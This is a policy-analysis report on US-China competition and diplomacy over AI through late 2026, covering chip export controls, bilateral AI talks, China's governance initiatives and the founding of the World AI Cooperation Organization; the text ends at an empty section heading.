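# China's calls for international cooperation on technology, and the prospects for US-China talks on AI

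## The two governments, the technology and the main events

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments compete over the technology and, since 2023, have also discussed it with each other. Chinese officials regularly propose that countries develop and govern AI together for the benefit of humanity. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). American officials restrict the sale to China of the chips that AI runs on, and these restrictions have continued during the talks. A new American chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

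### Models, chips and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a May 2026 interview, reprinted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leading companies. All three sell access to their best models but keep the parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) on machines they control. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Whether a model is open-weight matters for any agreement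 to restrain AI, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers want. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using some machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build, and South Korean companies dominate the fast memory that sits beside the processor. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Aidan Powers-Riggs pointed out that Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips would also deepen China's dependence on Taiwan. The Chinese substitutes are still weak. Huawei relies on the state-backed manufacturer SMIC. The memory maker CXMT has begun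 producing a type of memory that its Korean rivals first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

Because there are so few firms in the chain, a government that can direct even one of them can hold up the whole supply. Its usual tool is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. China also has export controls, notably on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. BIS does not always enforce its rules. It issued a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and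 formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) records.

### Kinds of talks and kinds of agreement

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, as when the two governments held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Track 1.5 talks bring officials and private experts together. At one in Beijing on 25 August 2026, Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, to discuss trade and cooperation on AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Track 2 talks are between private experts only. They cannot commit a government, so participants can often agree on a text sooner than officials could. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025) published the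 consensus text of one such dialogue on the digital economy, with a shared description of recent American tariffs, chip restrictions and listings of Chinese companies.

The documents that follow official talks also differ in how strongly they commit the two governments. A treaty is a single text that binds both states under international law once they have ratified it. A joint statement is also a single text that both governments have approved, but it is usually binding only politically. In parallel unilateral statements, each government publishes its own account and doesn't have to accept the other's wording. The understandings on AI that the two governments reached between 2024 and 2026 rest on parallel statements or something weaker.

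A readout is one government's published account of a meeting. The White House often issues its version as a fact sheet. Each government chooses what to include with its own public in mind, so a topic missing from a readout may still have been discussed. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Taiwan was central to the Chinese account and absent from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Rare earths appeared in the American text but not in China's main readout. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu (2026) argued that the accounts differed because Washington wanted to advertise deals, while Beijing wanted to promote a doctrine about how the two powers should behave. The consultancy The Asia Group, in *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), said Beijing may have left out rare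 earths to keep its room to bargain. The two governments' announcements also differed on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced an agreement to hold government talks on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement at that point.

By September 2026 the two governments' accounts had moved much closer on AI. The American text, which The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describe a new dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents in almost identical sentences. Where the Chinese text uses "AI", the American one uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", which is Trump's preferred name for the whole technology and does not mean machines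 beyond human ability. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording before publishing separately, so it is better evidence of a shared commitment than an item that only one side reports.

Spoken accounts are even weaker. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

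### Who acts for each government

The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks. Geopolitechs interpreted the choice of a regional department, rather than the officials who usually negotiate on AI, as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting largely as a way to steady relations with Washington. Four other Chinese bodies attended in support: the Ministry of Science and Technology, which directs research policy; the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online services, including chatbots; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees manufacturing and telecommunications; and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, which steers investment. The State Department and the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates security policy, led the American delegation,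 which included specialists in AI safety and critical technologies.

Trade negotiators have since taken over the AI talks. China's Ministry of Commerce, which handles trade talks and China's own export controls, announced in September 2026 that the two sides had held their "first" AI dialogue within the regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not count the Geneva talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led that round, as the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai said the trade teams took over because they meet more often and more reliably than anyone else, and that the talks would probably lean towards trade questions such as export controls as a result.

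The US Treasury is now also involved in the chip rules. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council both wrote and directed its November 2026 rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The two militaries keep a separate channel. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

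### How the two AI industries compare in late 2026

American companies have more money, better access to chips and the strongest models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counted 50 American models to China's 30 and put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). China led in research publications. It also has more companies developing AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Few of the Chinese firms have large financial reserves. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expect the Chinese industry to lose cash until at least 2030, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*.

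American officials are also trying to close two routes through which Chinese companies get much of their computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the companies get nearly a quarter of their supply by renting machines remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips, the Hindustan Times reported.

Published figures for the American lead in AI range from about 3% to two years, partly because they measure different things. A percentage compares test scores at one moment. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3%, "the lowest on record". Stanford had already reported a gap of 2.7% in April, so 3% could be a record low only within a single index. Each index scales its scores differently, so comparing figures from two indexes doesn't show a trend.

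A gap in months is easier to interpret, because it measures how long ago American models could do what the best Chinese ones do now. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Models appear at intervals and rarely match in score, as scaling01 explained in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so an analyst must choose whether to compare a Chinese model with the nearest American one above or below it, or to fit smooth lines through both series. The gap also varies by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that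 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

Trump puts the US lead in AI much higher than the measured estimates, which cluster around six to eight months. In September he described a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and added that some people say two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He cited no test, and he was explaining why he did not want to share technology. Tests of public models cannot rule out his figure, because companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

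There is also a dispute over how much China's position depends on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Ways of following include distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) and copying methods that American companies have shown to work. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

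Forecasts also differ. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the November chip rule to widen the gap in 2027. Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese developer Z.ai, said in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model before early 2027, though he spoke before the chip rule existed. Better measurement might not settle the policy question. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer.

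### Main events, October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Issued or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS imposes the first broad controls on advanced chips for China | BIS |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS widens the chip controls | BIS |
| 18 October 2023 | China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government |
| 15 November 2023 | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agree near San Francisco to hold AI talks | White House |
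| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold the first government talks on AI, in Geneva | Geopolitechs |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons, in Lima | Geopolitechs |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS tightens the chip controls again | BIS |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Legal 500 |
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek's rise sets off a fall in US technology shares | Gul |
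| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Legal 500 |
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Chinese government |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan and agree on a trade truce | DigiChina |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | President Trump |
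| Spring 2026 | Anthropic gives limited access to its Mythos model | DigiChina |
| Spring 2026 | A White House memo accuses Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI | Axios |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | The Asia Group |
| 19 May 2026 | China announces an agreement to hold government talks on AI | Xinhua |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| 17 July 2026 | China forms AI partnerships with 28 nations | Asia Times |
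| July 2026 | WAICO launches | Chinese government |
| 25 August 2026 | Track 1.5 dialogue meets in Beijing | MLex |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators hold their first AI dialogue | Global Times |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington; the two sides agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Xinhua |
| 2–3 November 2026 | Military working group on crisis communication meets in Washington | Global Times |
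| 19 November 2026 | BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Global Times |
| 27 November 2026 | Scheduled date of the next AI dialogue | UDN |
| Early December 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts a wider American lead in 2027 | The Straits Times |

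## What Chinese officials propose

Most Chinese proposals on technology start from the diplomatic phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind". Xi has used it abroad since 2013, and China's legislature added it to the preamble of the constitution in 2018. The phrase combines the idea that one country's troubles soon become everyone's, so governments should deal with them together, preferably at the United Nations, with the idea that each country should keep its own political system, without outside pressure or having to join a bloc. *A Global Community of Shared Future* (China's State Council Information Office, 2023) presents this as an answer to the problems of the age, rooted in Chinese tradition. In the same month, Vice President Han Zheng gave a UN speech titled *Build a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind*. Recent official translations often use "humanity" instead of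 "mankind" for the same Chinese wording.

### From a slogan to a set of documents

Xi first applied the phrase to technology in 2015, when he called for a shared future in cyberspace. China extended it to AI and science in autumn 2023, within three weeks of each other. On 18 October Xi announced an AI initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). A ministry spokesperson called it part of China's effort to advance the "shared future" vision, according to China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development*. China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General in a letter dated 23 October.

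China then proposed the *International Science and Technology Cooperation Initiative* (2023) on 6 November, at a Belt and Road science conference in Chongqing. Along with it, China put forward a narrower version of the slogan, a "global community of science and technology", according to Xinhua's *China proposes int'l science and technology cooperation initiative* (2023). WIPO's *Together for Innovation, Development for All* (2023) reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the conference's opening speech. He called for such a community again on 25 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for building global sci-tech community* (2026).

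The AI initiative has 11 recommendations, the science initiative has six, and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has 13 points. China's Foreign Ministry published the plan in the name of the Shanghai AI conference, not of the government. All three documents mostly list what countries "should" or "need to" do. They are not treaties, and they include no procedure for checking whether anyone follows their recommendations.

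In July 2026 the state planning agency and other departments issued another plan. It covers eight areas, from data and computing power to standards and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The consultancy Trivium China described it as a to-do list for WAICO, China's new AI organisation, in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026).

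In these documents and the accompanying speeches, Chinese officials ask for joint research and shared facilities, help for developing countries, common rules and ethics, and an end to technology barriers.

### Joint research and shared facilities

In the science initiative, China asks governments to let researchers and resources move freely across borders and to run large joint programmes on problems such as climate change, health and food security. The requests on AI are more specific. The 2025 action plan includes joint laboratories, shared datasets and open-source communities that span several countries. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that the planning agency included such communities in its own plan a year later. Research institutes and companies would do most of this work, and governments would have to permit and perhaps fund it. Neither the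 science initiative nor the 2025 plan sets a budget or starting date for these proposals.

China has made one offer in this area that outsiders can check. At the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026, it announced that it would open ten of its large research facilities to foreign scientists that year. Xinhua's *China to Open 10 Major Scientific Facilities to International Academia in 2026* (2026) named three: the 500-metre FAST radio telescope in Guizhou, an experimental fusion device in Anhui, and an installation in Heilongjiang that simulates conditions in space. ECNS, the English-language site of the state-run China News Service, added the Meridian Project, a network of ground stations that monitors the space environment. By then the network had served 267 organisations in 18 countries, including Germany and Brazil. A fifth facility, the Synergetic Extreme Condition User Facility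 (SECUF) near Beijing, lets physicists study materials at very low temperatures, under high pressure and in strong magnetic fields.

Ten large facilities are a modest share of China's total. Wang Yifang, a former director of the Institute of High Energy Physics, expects the country to have about 70 if it completes its plan for 2021 to 2025, according to Global Times' *Sharing extreme condition facilities with researchers from 11 countries* (2026).

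The announcement added a number and a year, but some of the access predates it. In January, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described FAST as open to the whole world, according to Xinhua's *China committed to bringing benefit of science, technology to whole humanity*. SECUF has had foreign users since it began trial operation in 2022. The Meridian figure includes past users and does not separate Chinese organisations from foreign ones. It is also unclear when the plan began. ECNS reported that China released it at the forum, while Xinhua described it as a project that China and foreign partners began in 2025.

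SECUF gives the clearest picture of what foreigners get in practice. Its managers told Global Times that they had made 500,000 hours available to users, and that foreign researchers accounted for 3% to 4% of those hours, or 15,000 to 20,000. These researchers came from 16 institutions in 11 countries. The managers hope to raise the foreign share to 20% by 2030. Researchers can apply twice a year, a committee selects proposals, and successful applicants pay nothing. A visiting team usually has two or three weeks. Global Times is a state newspaper and published the figures in a series about Chinese technology "for good", but the low foreign share is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

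Those who did come seem to have had real access. Germany's Max Planck Institute for Chemical Physics of Solids set up a joint research centre with SECUF's operator in 2024, and the partners have published results. A French group sent a student for three months of testing that both sides expected to be routine. A new Chinese beamline revealed something unexpected in the French sample, so the French group upgraded its own equipment.

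Foreign scientists have their own reasons to want such links. China Daily's *Science seen as key to tackling global challenges* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Brian Schmidt, at a meeting in Beijing in October 2026, argued for cooperation "wherever we can", as long as it is responsible. He recalled that Australian and Chinese astronomers began working together in 1963, when their countries had no diplomatic relations.

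None of the five facilities named above is an AI laboratory or a computing centre. The closest equivalent in AI to an open telescope is an open-weight model, and companies make the initial decision about whether to publish those. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for making AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said at the March forum that sharing models could speed up innovation everywhere and give China an edge over countries whose companies keep theirs closed, ECNS reported. So the policy suits Chinese companies for now, but that may change, for two reasons Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China gave in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Frontier models are expensive to train, which tempts companies to charge for access, and more capable models are riskier to release.

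### Help for developing countries

China's most measurable promises are to poorer countries. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), delivered at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, promises developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over the next five years. It also promises centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and says China will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, its AI-based weather warning system. China would have to carry out these promises itself, and by mid-2031 anyone will be able to count the places, centres and countries.

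Xi did not say what any of this would cost. The training programme is also small, averaging 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. That may be enough to train some officials and specialists in each country, but not a workforce.

Earlier promises were vaguer. In the 2023 science initiative, China undertook to set up a global research fund, without giving its size or a date. In the 2025 action plan, it encouraged "leading countries in AI" to help others with infrastructure, training and data. These would include the United States, but the plan does not oblige them to help. In *Address by Chinese Vice President Han Zheng at general debate*, Han (2026) told the UN General Assembly that China had mobilised over $23 billion and carried out more than 2,000 projects under the Global Development Initiative, a general aid and development programme. His passage on development had one sentence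 on AI, in which he called for developing it for good and narrowing the digital divide.

Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University, argue that AI governance has been shifting from principles to institutions, training and projects since the 2025 plan. Their starting point is that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, while many developing countries lack basic infrastructure. Xi's numbered pledges fit their account. The planning agency also published ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad, the third such collection in three years. Cases selected by a sponsor can show that projects exist, but not how well they work or how typical they are.

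Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, expects officials in Washington to dismiss much of the Chinese language on diversity and inclusion, but she points out that it is aimed at countries with no frontier AI company, which is most of the world. The offer may still appeal to those countries.

### Common rules and ethics

The Global AI Governance Initiative asks developers to make their systems easier to explain, predict and trace. It asks governments to sort AI systems into risk tiers, test them accordingly and pass laws on privacy and data security. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern the technology. But it doesn't answer the difficult questions of which risks would put a system in which tier, who would test it, and what would happen to a developer whose system failed.

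The 2025 action plan is somewhat more concrete. It gives a role in standards to three existing bodies, the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It backs two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. It proposes platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. If China and Indonesia did this, for example, a developer whose model had passed a test in Shanghai would not need to repeat it in Jakarta. Regulators in both countries would first have to agree on what a good test is, and the plan sets no date for that.

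China wants common AI rules that let each country keep its own political standards. Under its 2023 AI initiative, companies that sell AI abroad would have to obey local law strictly, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". An American chatbot in China would therefore have to follow Chinese censorship rules. A separate ethics plan from July 2026, which China's industry ministry helped guide, calls on countries to govern AI in ways that suit their own circumstances, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

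The proposals are also meant for use within China. In November 2023 Gao Lin, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, told a meeting of China's cybersecurity standards committee that the AI initiative should guide the writing of standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, recorded the remark.

Chinese leaders have lately become more explicit about AI safety. In Shanghai, Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote for DigiChina that this was his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She was not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase, which is a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. "Controllable" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity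 or a preference for domestic technology.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the change follows from China's technical progress. While Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as a problem for other countries. Now that the models are closer to the frontier, she argues, China needs to engage with these concerns if it wants other countries to accept it as a leader. She thinks China's actual requirements for the underlying models are still modest.

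### An end to technology barriers

Of China's proposals, lifting technology restrictions would require the largest concession from Washington and the smallest from Beijing. In the AI initiative, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and objects to governments that disrupt the supply chain through monopolies and unilateral coercion. The science initiative uses harsher language about "hegemonic and bullying acts" that use national security as a pretext. In the 2025 plan, the request is simply to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Han told the UN in September 2026 that building walls, decoupling and cutting off supplies harm everyone.

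These passages are obviously aimed at US chip controls, though they do not name the United States. In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), the Associated Press took Xi's July complaint about "overstretching" national security as a rebuke to Washington. To meet China's request, the United States and the allies that restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines would have to lift or narrow their rules. China sets no timetable for this and offers nothing specific in exchange.

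The Chinese position is less absolute than the rhetoric. The 2025 plan calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, which implies that governments may hold back sensitive ones. Xi likewise objected only to stretching national security too far. American officials defend the chip controls by arguing that advanced chips are sensitive. The two governments therefore accept a similar principle but disagree about where it applies, and neither the plan nor Xi's speech offers a test for deciding particular cases. A strict rule against unilateral coercion in supply chains might also apply to China's own export controls on rare earths.

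### How officials combine openness with self-reliance

Chinese officials who call for open science often call for self-reliance in the same speech. On 4 March 2026 Lou Qinjian, a spokesman for the National People's Congress, China's legislature, was asked about humanoid robots. He said that robots able to sense, think and act like people would require global collaboration. He then said that the key to innovation was to have "home-grown, risk-controllable core technologies", according to Xinhua's *China urges open, fair global sci-tech ecosystem while prioritizing self-reliance* (2026). Three weeks later, in the speech where he called for a global science and technology community, Ding promised that China would speed up its drive for self-reliance over the next five years.

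Xi emphasised different themes to different audiences. On 8 July he addressed about 4,300 people at the national science conference in Beijing, and nearly all of his speech concerned China's own strength (full text in Hubei Daily, 2026). He set out six tasks for making China a leading power in science and technology by 2035. Among other things, he wanted China to secure its own supply of advanced research instruments, scientific data and journals, and to recruit talented young scientists from overseas while many are on the move. He discussed global governance in one sentence at the end of the sixth task, saying China should take a deep part in it, publicise Chinese positions and gain more say in international rule-making.

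Nine days later, before foreign guests in Shanghai, Xi compared AI development to a symphony that no country should play alone. He did not mention self-reliance. But Beijing does not hide the domestic message from foreigners. The state news agency's English summary of the 8 July speech, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (Xinhua, 2026), opened with it. A Chinese article by Xinhua (2026) presented the speech as a commitment to both self-reliance and global governance, and quoted foreign prize-winners who praised it.

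Chinese policy reconciles international cooperation with self-reliance partly by applying them to different kinds of work. Scientists from many countries can study basic questions together, while China develops for itself the technologies that an adversary could cut off, such as the chips and software Chinese companies depend on. The new Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, supports international work on "fundamental and frontier scientific challenges", according to Xinhua, and the facilities in the open-science plan fit that description.

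Officials and scientists also argue that strength at home makes cooperation easier. Zhou Rui, who runs one of SECUF's measuring stations, told Global Times that foreign researchers come because the facility can do things that others cannot. On this view, a country needs something of its own to offer if it wants to attract partners, and it can be open at less risk if it can survive being cut off.

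This argument has some merit, since a buyer that has lost access to a product, or expects to, will look for a substitute whatever its views on free trade. But self-reliance cannot be only a response to American chip controls. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), writing for Xinhua, describe it as a priority since the Communist Party congress of 2012, ten years before the first broad controls. They also report that on his first regional visit of 2026, Xi went to a Beijing technology park whose companies make operating systems, databases and servers, and called self-reliance the key to becoming a strong modern country. China seems very unlikely to drop the policy even if Washington lifted the controls.

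Critics call China's approach one-sided because it is trying to need less foreign technology while encouraging other countries to use more Chinese technology. Writing for DigiChina, Schaefer described the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models as a chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology. A developing country that accepted China's offer would gain cheap and capable tools but not the independence that China seeks for itself, although it could keep running any open-weight model it had already downloaded.

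Costigan doubts that Beijing would support self-reliance everywhere. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to depend less on Chinese models and training data. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing approving, despite its calls for respect for other cultures. But Taiwan is an extreme case because China claims it as its own territory, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat a similar project in Brazil or Kenya.

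China's handling of its own open models may be a better test of its calls for cooperation. Arcesati noted media reports in July that Beijing might restrict access to some of them. She could not tell whether officials were worried about unsafe AI or about losing technology and know-how to foreigners. If Beijing restricted access mainly to prevent such losses, it would be putting up a technology barrier for much the same reason American officials give for theirs.

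## The organisations China has set up, and what they show about its aims

Since July 2026 China has had its own organisation to promote these proposals, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 when he opened the World AI Conference in the city, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Fudan University noted that China already had Shanghai in mind for the headquarters. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, in India's Outlook Business, described the plan as a counterweight to Western rule-making. In June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up its preparations and that all parties were welcome to join, according to Zhao (2026), *China welcomes wider participation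 in global AI cooperation body*. The signing ceremony took place a month later.

### Who has joined

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement at the launch, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Asia Times counted 28 AI partners, almost certainly the same countries without China. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August Wang was referring to 38 founding states, and the ministry still gave that number in November.

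The table uses the list of 37 countries from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which came out before Wang gave the higher figure.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
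| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed, as The Business Times' *Waico* pointed out. Some large democracies have, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but India has stayed out. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation when Anna Sytnik wrote about the organisation in the newspaper Kommersant (2026). Sytnik is a Russian member of an expert council for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil.

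SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Those shares are a poor measure of their importance in AI, since China is the only one of them with companies near the frontier.

### Seat, organs, votes and money

WAICO's short founding agreement gives it four purposes: to make AI available to all, to widen international cooperation, to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it, and to deal with AI's risks together. The organisation may work only on civilian AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the agreement article by article.

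WAICO's functions are mostly coordination. It is to match countries that need AI products with countries that can supply them, help with training, bring national rules and technical standards closer together, encourage open-source work, and support the UN's discussions on AI. None of these functions involves inspecting developers or giving companies orders. Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day produce binding rules that the UN would find hard to ignore. Its members would first have to agree on them, which may be hard for governments as different as Brazil's and Belarus's.

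The organisation has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Each member has one vote in the Council, and at least two-thirds of the members must attend a session. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories became members, 26 could hold a session, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. China has no veto, so at a session of that size it would need eight other members to vote with it to block a decision.

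The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, so WAICO could begin with only three members. Two of them would make a quorum and could decide everything if they agreed. (Magliveras writes that one vote would be enough, but a two-thirds majority of two is two votes.) The same threshold applied to China's mediation organisation in Hong Kong, which began work in August 2025 after China, Nicaragua and Venezuela had ratified its statute, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM).

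Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes, with a separate class for the poorest. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's purposes.

Sytnik found several gaps in the agreement. It has no ceiling on one donor's share of the budget, no compulsory public register of gifts and no procedure for conflicts of interest. WAICO also lacks a permanent scientific body, although it plans to work on technical standards. Members are to settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. Sytnik doubts that equal votes will give members an equal part in preparing decisions, which seems fair. If China hosts the Secretariat and Chinese donors provide most of the funding,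 Chinese officials will have considerable influence over what reaches the Council for a vote.

### What WAICO has done since July

So far the organisation has done very little beyond setting itself up. Its leadership was still undecided in August, according to SESEC. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the decision published by Beijing Daily. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it, but still referred to preparations to establish the organisation, Xinhua reported. He promised practical cooperation and training aimed at the Global South, but named no project.

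Russia followed, with Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signing a decree to accept the agreement, the broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November. The Russian site Klerk reports that both the decree and the agreement take effect on 26 November. That date probably applies only to the decree, because the agreement cannot take effect until a third ratification, and China had completed the first only 20 days earlier.

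The day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 training places, regional AI centres and weather warnings for 30 countries. These are China's own promises, and it could keep them without WAICO. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, similarly writes in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that, on present evidence, WAICO looks like "an institutionalized container" for work that China was already doing with one country at a time.

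### Training, data and regional plans

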